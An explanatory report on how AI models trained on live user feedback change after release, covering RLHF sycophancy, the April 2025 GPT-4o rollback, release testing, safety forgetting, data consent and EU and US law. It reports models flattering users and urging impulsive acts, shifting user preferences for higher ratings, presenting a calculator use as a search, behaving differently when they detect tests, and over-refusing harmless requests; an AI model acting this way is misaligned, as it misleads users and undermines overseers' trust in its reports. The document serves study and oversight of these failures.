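Limiting optimisation reduces the damage from a flawed reward without removing the flaw. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty:

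new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s × reward)

Here s is the strength of optimisation, or one divided by the penalty's multiplier. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. Under the formula, agreement rises to 29% when s is 0.5, to 40% when s is 1 and to 65% when s is 2. Weaker optimisation makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would stay below 3% when s is 1, so reliable knowledge at the start does protect against sycophancy.

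Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, picking the top answer out of four raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 59%.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to stop sycophancy from rising during training. In this example, the penalty would be one point and would leave the original 20% in place. Developers would also have to recognise which claims were false, because penalising all agreement would teach a model to contradict users who are right.

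### When the user's preferences change

All these remedies assume that there is a stable answer to what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops that assumption. In the usual mathematical model of decisions over time, a fixed function assigns a reward to each event. In this paper's version, the function represents a person's current preferences, which can change in response to what the AI does. The same event can then have two different values:

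R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′)

In this formula, s is the situation, a is the AI's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ and θ′ are the person's preferences before and after the change.

Suppose the lonely user at first values an evening with friends at 8 and an evening with a chatbot at 3. After a month of daily conversations, they value an evening with friends at 4 and one with the chatbot at 7. Training on the chatbot's higher ratings would favour whatever caused the change, even though by their original standards the user has swapped evenings worth 8 for evenings worth 3.

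There is little evidence so far that training on feedback teaches models this kind of slow influence. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two turns, and when they tried up to ten turns, training was too unstable to make the models much more harmful. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that an agreeable chatbot can change how people feel about their social lives within three weeks, but they instructed the chatbot to be agreeable rather than training it on the participants' reactions.

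A better objective may not be enough. The 2024 paper compares eight definitions of AI alignment with someone whose preferences can change. Each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, judging the chatbot by the user's original preferences would remove its incentive to draw them away from their friends, but the same rule would penalise an assistant for helping someone who hated cooking learn to enjoy it.

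## Testing, releasing and reversing updates

Before developers release an updated model, they can test it, ask experts to try it and show it to a small share of users. These checks can catch a fault, such as a learned tendency to flatter users, before it reaches most users. If a fault still gets through, developers can restore an earlier version (a rollback). OpenAI took most of these steps in April 2025 and still released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

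### From checkpoint to release

The steps usually start with tests that involve no users and end with everyone on the new version:

| Step | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | The old and new checkpoints attempt the same fixed tasks | Lost skills and the return of known faults | Faults nobody has written a test for |
| Safety tests | Testers ask for forbidden help or try to trick the model into giving it | Harm that testers expect, even if it is rare in ordinary use | Harm to people who aren't misusing the model |
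| Expert trials | People who know the model well talk to it freely | Unexpected changes, such as an odd tone | How common a fault is |
| Small A/B test | Randomly chosen users get the new version | Changes in common reactions, such as ratings and return visits | Rare or slow harm, and faults that users like |
| Staged release | Developers raise the share of users in steps | Crashes and faults that cause many complaints | Harm that builds up more slowly than the release |
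| Monitoring | Staff and software examine complaints and samples of conversations | Faults that appear only in real use | Faults that neither users nor monitors recognise |

Harm that is both rare and unexpected can pass safety tests, expert trials and monitoring. Safety testers can find rare harm by provoking it on purpose, but they have to know what to provoke. Expert trials and monitoring can reveal a fault that nobody predicted, but only if it is common enough for somebody to come across it.

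Developers need to test the version they plan to release as well as each change that went into it. Ten changes can each look harmless alone, but they form 45 pairs, and any pair could interact badly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model.

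The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A change in weighting can have this effect even if both rewards stay the same. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, while the reward from ratings is 2 points higher for the flattering answer. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total and the ratings for 10%, the frank answer scores 0.7 points higher overall (0.9 − 0.2). If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.8 − 0.6). OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

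The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed or dismissed their concern. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI trusted the figures over the testers' impressions and released the update:

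- On Thursday 24 April, the release began. It reached all users on Friday.
- By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm quickly.
- On Monday 28 April, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

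### The figures behind the decision

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail about the A/B test in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to the few with the best intelligence and safety scores, then tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

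Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI could have written a test for the problem before release.

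The A/B test was badly suited to revealing the model's sycophancy. OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. Since people often like agreement, a sycophantic model could do well in both training and the test. A much larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model deserved it.

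The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too sycophantic. The company kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Those cases are weak evidence about HH, the withdrawn version, because it was in use for only a few days.

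### Whether OpenAI changed its process

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It also planned to let some volunteers try models early, improve its A/B tests and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The clearest change has been in testing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main chat model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI doesn't state whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the improvement may look larger than it was.

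OpenAI also publishes more about small updates. In October 2025, it compared test results for two versions of GPT-5 dated seven weeks apart. The release notes for a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, described changes in the style of its answers, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. Nearly 200 partners tried the larger GPT-5.5 before release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the promised early trial, although business partners may use a model differently from ordinary volunteers.

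It is harder to tell whether concerns about behaviour can now stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update, gives results from long conversations with simulated users about self-harm. In these, about 9.9% of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online tests, released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

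That may have been reasonable, because OpenAI had designed the simulated conversations to be unusually difficult. But OpenAI again released a model despite a warning that conflicted with results from real users, and an online test may be too small to measure harm this rare.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI writes that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent, but that it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. A higher return rate can reflect a more useful product but doesn't prove it, since people also returned more often to HH.

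### How large an A/B test must be

To plan an A/B test, a team can estimate how many responses it needs in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the current rate of the outcome the team is counting, and d is the change it wants to detect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) describe this as a widely adopted rule of thumb in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*. The 16 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d, so a test planned this way will still miss one such change in five.

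Suppose users give a heart to 0.1% of responses, about the rate at Meta. The moderate version of Meta's assistant raised that rate by 9.7%, so d is 0.000097:

16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.000097² ≈ 1.7 million

The aggressive version raised it by 28%, so d is 0.00028 and each group needs only about 200,000 responses. Because d is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many responses.

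The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but one person's reactions tend to be alike. Someone who gives hearts freely will do so again and again, so 20 of that person's messages are less informative than one message each from 20 people. If each user sends m messages and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the required number of messages grows by a factor of about:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

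With 20 messages per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 3.3 million messages instead of 1.7 million, from about 166,000 people.

Zhou, Lu and Shallah describe an example in which the standard formula gives 1,440 sessions per group, but allowing for repeat visits raises this to 3,986. They also describe a real test that needed four weeks, although they would have run it for only one under the standard formula.

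Rare harms require even larger tests. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a dangerous answer from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. With p set midway between the two rates, the formula gives a sample size of 2.4 million independent responses per group. A person or an automated check also has to recognise each dangerous answer, because ratings and usage figures may not reveal it. If reviewers read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harm, they can rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,700, with 95% confidence.

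### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to look for uncommon faults in a new model without exposing users to them. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Other models then check the new answers for known and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI makes the same measurements on real use to see how accurate its predictions were.

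In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations. Where the rate of a type of forbidden content later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13.

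The method is less reliable for estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it predicted the rates of only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour more accurately than assuming no change would have. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and expects to reduce these differences.

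Replayed conversations look real, which is useful because models may behave better when they detect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it classified conventional tests correctly almost every time.

OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one answer, so it can't show where a whole conversation with the new model would lead. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but those experiments may not have covered faults that build up slowly.

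### What an update can erase

Training a model on something new can weaken what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can affect safe behaviour as well as skills. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, argues that developers should therefore measure forgetting over the whole series of training stages rather than after just one.

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured how harmless training affects safety. They trained two small models on code completion, German news summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. After each round, they made 240 harmful requests and counted how many the model fulfilled.

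On average, the share rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of training. Training on science questions raised it to only 10.4% when it came first, but to an average of 47.7% when it came last. A developer who tested each kind of training only on the original model would have missed most of that increase.

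Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tried to protect the models by mixing 500 safety examples into each round's 5,000 task examples. In one version, the model learned to give the safe answers in those examples. In another, it learned to keep the original model's probabilities for them. The table shows averages over three of the six orders:

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: harmless requests refused |
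|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original probabilities | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training Mistral to give safe answers nearly eliminated harmful ones, but made it refuse about five times as many of the test's harmless requests, which were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Scores on code, summaries and science questions barely differed between the methods, so tests of those skills would not have revealed the change.

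Keeping the original probabilities prevented most of the damage but also preserved the original faults. Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests because it had done so at the start. These are small, older models, and the researchers trained only small sets of added weights, so the percentages may not apply to a current commercial model. The results are still good evidence that an update can be unsafe even when its training data are harmless.

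On-policy training seems to cause less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers preserved old skills better than supervised training. The amount of forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the new and original models on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between divergence and lost performance was only 0.52. A large divergence is therefore a reason to test more, though a model may lose skills even when the divergence is small.

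### Overseeing frequent updates

An evaluation measures one checkpoint. If a team releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, nobody will still be using the tested version when a week-long A/B test ends.

The system can also change while its models stay the same. GPT-5 uses a router to decide which model should answer each request, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as users switching models. Testing each model alone would not show whether the router had started sending more medical questions to the weaker one.

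Small losses can accumulate too. If a team accepts any update that scores no more than half a point below the previous version, the score could fall by 15 points over 30 updates even though each one passed the check. The team can prevent this by also comparing every update with a fixed reference version. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs, Llama's rate of fulfilling harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 28.7% after the first update and to 30.4% after the second. The second update added only 1.7 points, but the model was already about five times as likely to comply as the original.

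Developers can combine several ways of keeping control:

| Measure | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | Staff can trace a fault to a particular change and restore an earlier version | Records do not detect faults |
| Fixed test suites | Every version faces the same tasks | Models can outgrow the tests or learn to pass them |
| Limits on change between reviews | Many small updates can't add up unnoticed | A small change can still be harmful |
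| Triggers for a full review | Experts spend their time on the riskiest updates | The team has to choose the right warning signs |

**Version records** need to include more than a model's name. In August 2026, ChatGPT used a new GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding tool Codex still used the July version, which had the same name. A useful record would include the date, weights, training data, rewards, standing instructions and test results. OpenAI now adds dated corrections to some of its reports. For example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company corrected some health scores because it had set up the test wrongly.

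**Fixed test suites** are most useful when developers keep old checkpoints and rerun the tests on them. OpenAI warns that scores from different reports are generally not comparable because its tests, policies and graders change. Teams also need new cases, since a model can learn to handle the known ones. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of attacks meant to trick it into giving harmful help. Half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data.

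**Limits on change** could apply to the number of updates, the time or the KL divergence since the last full review. A limit on updates is easy to enforce but counts a minor correction the same as a new reward. A limit on divergence accounts for the size of the change, but the evidence on forgetting suggests that it should not be the only limit.

Triggers for an expert review could include a new reward, a new source of user data, a clear drop in a safety test score or an objection from expert testers. (Some laws also impose duties on developers who substantially modify a system.) OpenAI's HH update would have met at least two of these conditions, because OpenAI had added a reward based on ratings and its testers were uneasy. But a trigger based on test scores can cause many false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance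 of at least one false alarm is 64%. Repeating a failed test on new cases before calling in experts would avoid many unnecessary reviews.

People can't review every checkpoint in depth when a model changes several times a day. It is more practical to test each checkpoint automatically against a fixed reference, and to stop further releases when a limit or trigger requires a full review.

### Going back to an earlier version

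Rollback works only if the team has kept an earlier version that is good enough. GG was available, but it was sycophantic too. Teams should run new tests on both the version they are withdrawing and the one they plan to restore. They may need to restore an even earlier version and lose some skills.

Changing a model's standing instructions is faster than rolling back an update, so OpenAI tried that first. But OpenAI notes that such instructions usually affect a model's answers less than training does, which makes them better as a temporary measure.

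Restoring the earlier weights does not undo everything the faulty version did. A user may already have quit a job on its advice. If the system stores notes between conversations, some may contain the faulty version's errors. Its conversations and ratings may also be in the data for the next round of training, where thumbs-up ratings for flattery could bring the fault back. The team has to find these records and correct or remove them separately, which is much easier if each is labelled with the version that produced it.

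Users may also object to losing a version they like. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that some users petitioned for its return, including people who called it a best friend. When OpenAI later replaced GPT-5.3 as the default, it let paying subscribers keep using the old model for three months. This gives people time to adjust, but it also exposes them for longer to any safety fault in the old version.

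## Consent, representation and legal duties

Some users petitioned OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back, while others had stopped trusting ChatGPT because it flattered them. A company that trains one model for everyone has to settle such disagreements. If it trains on live feedback, the outcome depends on who gives feedback and which conversations the company's terms allow it to use. The law also imposes duties, some specifically for systems that keep learning after release.

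### Whose feedback enters the loop

Rating answers is voluntary, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the rated Claude conversations they studied may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic exchanges. Users who never rate answers can influence a model only through their behaviour, and those who leave because the model handles their language badly soon stop providing data.

Developers can recruit people instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes several public collections of preferences. Chatbot Arena takes votes from anyone who visits its website. PRISM, which began at the University of Oxford, paid people from underrepresented countries to take part. Meta's Community Alignment dataset recruited 15,000 people in five countries through a polling company. Some developers have models generate the preferences, so the results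 depend on the judging model and whoever wrote its instructions.

A balanced sample will still contain people who want opposite things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, covering 75 countries. Respondents disagreed about whether a model should behave like a human and about safety guardrails.

These disagreements also occur within countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked nationally representative samples in five countries which answers they preferred, using answers that differed along two dimensions of cultural values. Preferences varied considerably within every country, but language models gave much more uniform answers to the same prompts. This uniformity limits what live feedback can reveal. If both answers in a comparison take the same outlook, choosing between them won't show that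 the user wanted a different one.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared seven models with human opinion and found a closer match in the US, Canada and Chile than in China, India or Indonesia. Part of this difference may have little to do with training, since the models tended to be closer to countries whose opinions were near the human average.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites research indicating that an overall score can hide disagreement between demographic groups. It also cites evidence that people give too little weight to factual errors and too much to an assertive tone. A more representative sample of people would not correct such biases if most people share them.

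### When a majority sets the default

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 600 want it to joke and chat like a friend while 400 want plain answers. If everyone compares the two styles, 60% of the comparisons favour the friendly one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the friendly style a score about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4.

Training can turn this modest majority preference into a strong tendency in the model. In the idealised formula for RLHF with a KL penalty, a model that starts out friendly half the time becomes friendly 60% of the time at an optimisation strength of 1, and 88% at a strength of 5. At the higher strength, the 400 people who wanted plain answers would seldom get them.

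The larger group doesn't always win, however. If 1% of those who like the friendly style and 3% of those who dislike it give feedback, the developer receives 6 responses in favour and 12 against. At the same strength of 5, training would make the model friendly only 3% of the time, even though 600 people like that style.

Reweighting can correct for unequal response rates. Counting each of the 6 responses as 100 users and each of the 12 as about 33 would restore the 60 to 40 split. But the developer would need to know how many of the users who gave no feedback belong to each group, and here the groups differ only in the preference the developer is trying to measure. Weighting feedback by country or age is easier, but it works only if people who give feedback resemble silent users of the same country and age.

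Large weights also make an estimate less precise. If only 10 of 1,000 ratings come from a group that makes up 20% of users, each of those 10 must count about 25 times as much as a rating from anyone outside the group. The reweighted average is about as precise as an average of 215 ratings from a balanced sample.

Even perfect weights produce a single default, so the 400 would still not get the tone they want. A tone setting would let all 1,000 people choose, provided they find it. Separate models could do the same, but they cost more to run and divide the feedback between them, so the smaller group's model learns from fewer examples. A setting is a poor way to resolve disputes about guardrails, because a user who switches off a safeguard may harm somebody else.

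For rules that apply to everyone, developers can use deliberative input, in which a representative group hears the arguments and recommends a rule. The group can consider how strongly people are affected, which a count of preferences ignores. If a friendly tone slightly pleases 600 people but makes 20 others dependent on the chatbot, the group might recommend limiting that tone.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. The exercise showed that public input can shape a model's training, but participants voted online and had little chance to debate. Such a process is too slow to review every update, but it could set limits on what training on ratings may change.

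### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. GitHub adopted the same default for individual Copilot users on 24 April 2026. GitHub's data include suggestions that programmers accept or modify, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

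Anthropic trains on consumers' chats if they allow it, as its *Is my data used for model training?* explains. Google uses chats to improve its models while the Keep Activity setting is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Product | What a rating or other feedback may release | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training | No training unless the organisation opts in |
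| Claude | The whole conversation, which Anthropic stores for up to five years | No training by default, but ratings are an exception |
| Gemini | With Keep Activity off, the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files | Different terms may apply |
| GitHub Copilot | Ratings fall under the same opt-out as other data | Business and Enterprise users excluded |

Giving a rating can change what a company may use. Suppose someone who has opted out of training pastes a medical letter into ChatGPT, asks about it, and clicks thumbs-down because one answer was too long. The click may make the letter available for training. Users can easily miss this exception to the opt-out. A version of OpenAI's page dated 13 March 2026 did not mention it, though the current help page does.

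Organisations have more control. According to Anthropic's page for commercial customers, the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for all its members. OpenAI lets organisations choose whether to share feedback, test data or API inputs and outputs.

The choice to allow training can also change how long a company keeps data. In *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), Anthropic announced that it would keep data for five years if a user allowed training. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms, and after that they had to choose a training setting to keep using Claude. Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default. If the Keep Activity setting is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours, but it can keep them much longer if the user gives feedback.

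These choices are not always consent in the legal sense. In the EU and UK, Google's legal basis for using chats to improve its models is "legitimate interests", while for audio and live recordings it is consent. Users can withdraw consent, but they have to object if they don't want their data used under legitimate interests. The Keep Activity setting doesn't control whether Google anonymises chats and uses the resulting data to improve its services.

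The terms also affect whose feedback developers receive. If business accounts are excluded from training by default, a model used mainly in offices may learn mostly from people with individual accounts. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on the data of customers who enable Privacy Mode. Programmers with sensitive code have more reason to enable it, so Cursor's live training may under-represent their work.

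### Why deleting a log leaves its effect

Deleting a conversation removes the record, but not the changes that training has already made to the weights. Each update combines many examples into small adjustments to weights that the whole model uses, so no separate part of the model holds one user's contribution. Subtracting that user's adjustment wouldn't exactly undo its effect, because every later update started from the altered weights.

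Live training also makes one user's influence harder to remove, because their feedback can change the answers that other people react to. Suppose one user's complaint makes a model slightly more likely to use bullet points, and 500 other people react to its bulleted answers. The developer could restore an earlier checkpoint and retrain without the complaint, but the 500 reactions would still concern answers that the complaint had helped to produce.

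Developers can limit the retraining that a deletion requires by dividing the training data among several smaller models and retraining only the one that used the deleted data. They can also use "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to weaken the influence of particular data, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains. One conversation usually has very little effect on a large model, though a model can sometimes memorise unusual text and repeat it.

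The providers' privacy controls mostly apply to future use. OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations, and its *Data Controls FAQ* says that switching training off does not delete existing chats. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Before using ratings, Anthropic separates them from users' IDs. This protects privacy but may make a person's ratings harder to find if they later want them removed.

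### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant usually falls outside this category.

The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety laws, such as AI in medical devices. The postponement directly covers Articles 14 and 15, on oversight and robustness, but not Articles 43 and 72. Those two will still have little practical effect before the same dates, because the rules that define high-risk systems are also postponed.

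Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for faults, override its output and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may do little to stop them from approving outputs without checking them.

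Information about a system's limitations can become outdated if the system keeps learning. A recruiter may know that a screening tool misjudges career breaks, but an update could correct that fault and introduce another. Article 14 lets the recruiter reject a recommendation, but it doesn't specifically require the provider to announce each update. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, so they would need to keep that figure up to date.

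Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect what a system learns later. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk "as far as possible", according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Suppose a recruitment tool ranks 100 applicants, recruiters read only the top 20, and the tool learns from whom they invite. If it wrongly ranks a good applicant 60th, nobody reads that application, so the error never enters the training data. The provider could reduce the problem by also showing recruiters a few randomly chosen applicants from below the top 20.

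The phrase "as far as possible" sets no measurable limit, so providers and regulators may disagree about how much bias is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15.

Finding bias may require sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article allows similar processing for other AI systems in some cases, and mentions those whose outputs influence later inputs.

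### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

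Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The exception covers changes to both the system and "its performance", so a general statement that the system will learn from users probably isn't enough. The provider would also need to describe how that learning may affect performance.

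For example, the provider of a recruitment tool could state that it will retrain the model each week on recruiters' decisions, keep accuracy above 90% on a fixed test, and keep error rates for men and women within two percentage points of each other. If an update missed either target, the provider would withdraw it. Such a plan could cover many updates, but it would not cover using the tool to decide whom to dismiss.

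For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, providers assess their own systems, so a new assessment may not involve an outside expert. Biometric systems and regulated products can require assessment by an independent body.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release and throughout its lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). The European Commission's *Recital 155* links this monitoring to risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must follow a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

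If a high-risk system is on the market before these requirements apply, its provider generally has to comply only after making "significant changes" to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The amendment leaves it unclear whether months of small weight updates count as a change of design.

### Change plans for medical devices

US law has a similar exception for medical devices. Manufacturers often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

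FDA guidance recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff position an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and noted that the manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan to allow for future modifications. Congress wrote such plans into law nearly three years later.

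A plan of this kind allows a series of tested updates, but it does not allow the device to learn whatever users might teach it. The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining heart-imaging software to work with another ultrasound probe could qualify. Training it to diagnose lung disease would change its purpose and normally require a new application.

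The FDA's approach gives outsiders more control than Article 43 does for most high-risk uses, because a regulator reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. It suits medical devices better than general assistants, because a manufacturer can define a good heart image and test for it, but nobody can list everything users may ask a chatbot to do.

### Modified models in California and New York

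California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training on live feedback counts towards it.

Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

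SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a change to a model is a substantial modification that needs a new report. Because the law sets no numerical threshold, developers can adapt the rule to different kinds of update, but they can also choose a threshold that few updates would reach. The law doesn't require the state to approve a modified model before release.

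New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law. Like that law, the amended act relies on published frameworks and disclosure about new or substantially modified models. Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, whether or not they have just updated a model.

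### Rules for a version and a model that changes daily

A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours could produce about 1,750 versions a year. Under a disclosure rule like California's, it might publish 1,750 nearly identical reports if every update counted as substantial, or none if each update was too small to count. Assessing only the latest update could also leave gradual changes undetected.

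The EU's definition of substantial modification handles gradual change somewhat better, because it refers to the initial assessment and to whether the system still complies. A provider can't excuse a non-compliant system by showing that its last update was small. But the provider has to notice the non-compliance first, so the rule depends on frequent testing.

Plans approved in advance work best when developers can specify both the change and an acceptable result. Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have described its plan to add a reward based on users' ratings. But no one could have learned from a description of the training method alone that the combined changes would make the model more sycophantic. A useful plan would also have needed a limit on sycophancy, a test for it and a commitment to stop the release if the model exceeded the limit.

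Continuous monitoring suits frequent updates better because it doesn't require deciding when one version ends and another begins. However, it usually finds a problem only after some people have experienced it.

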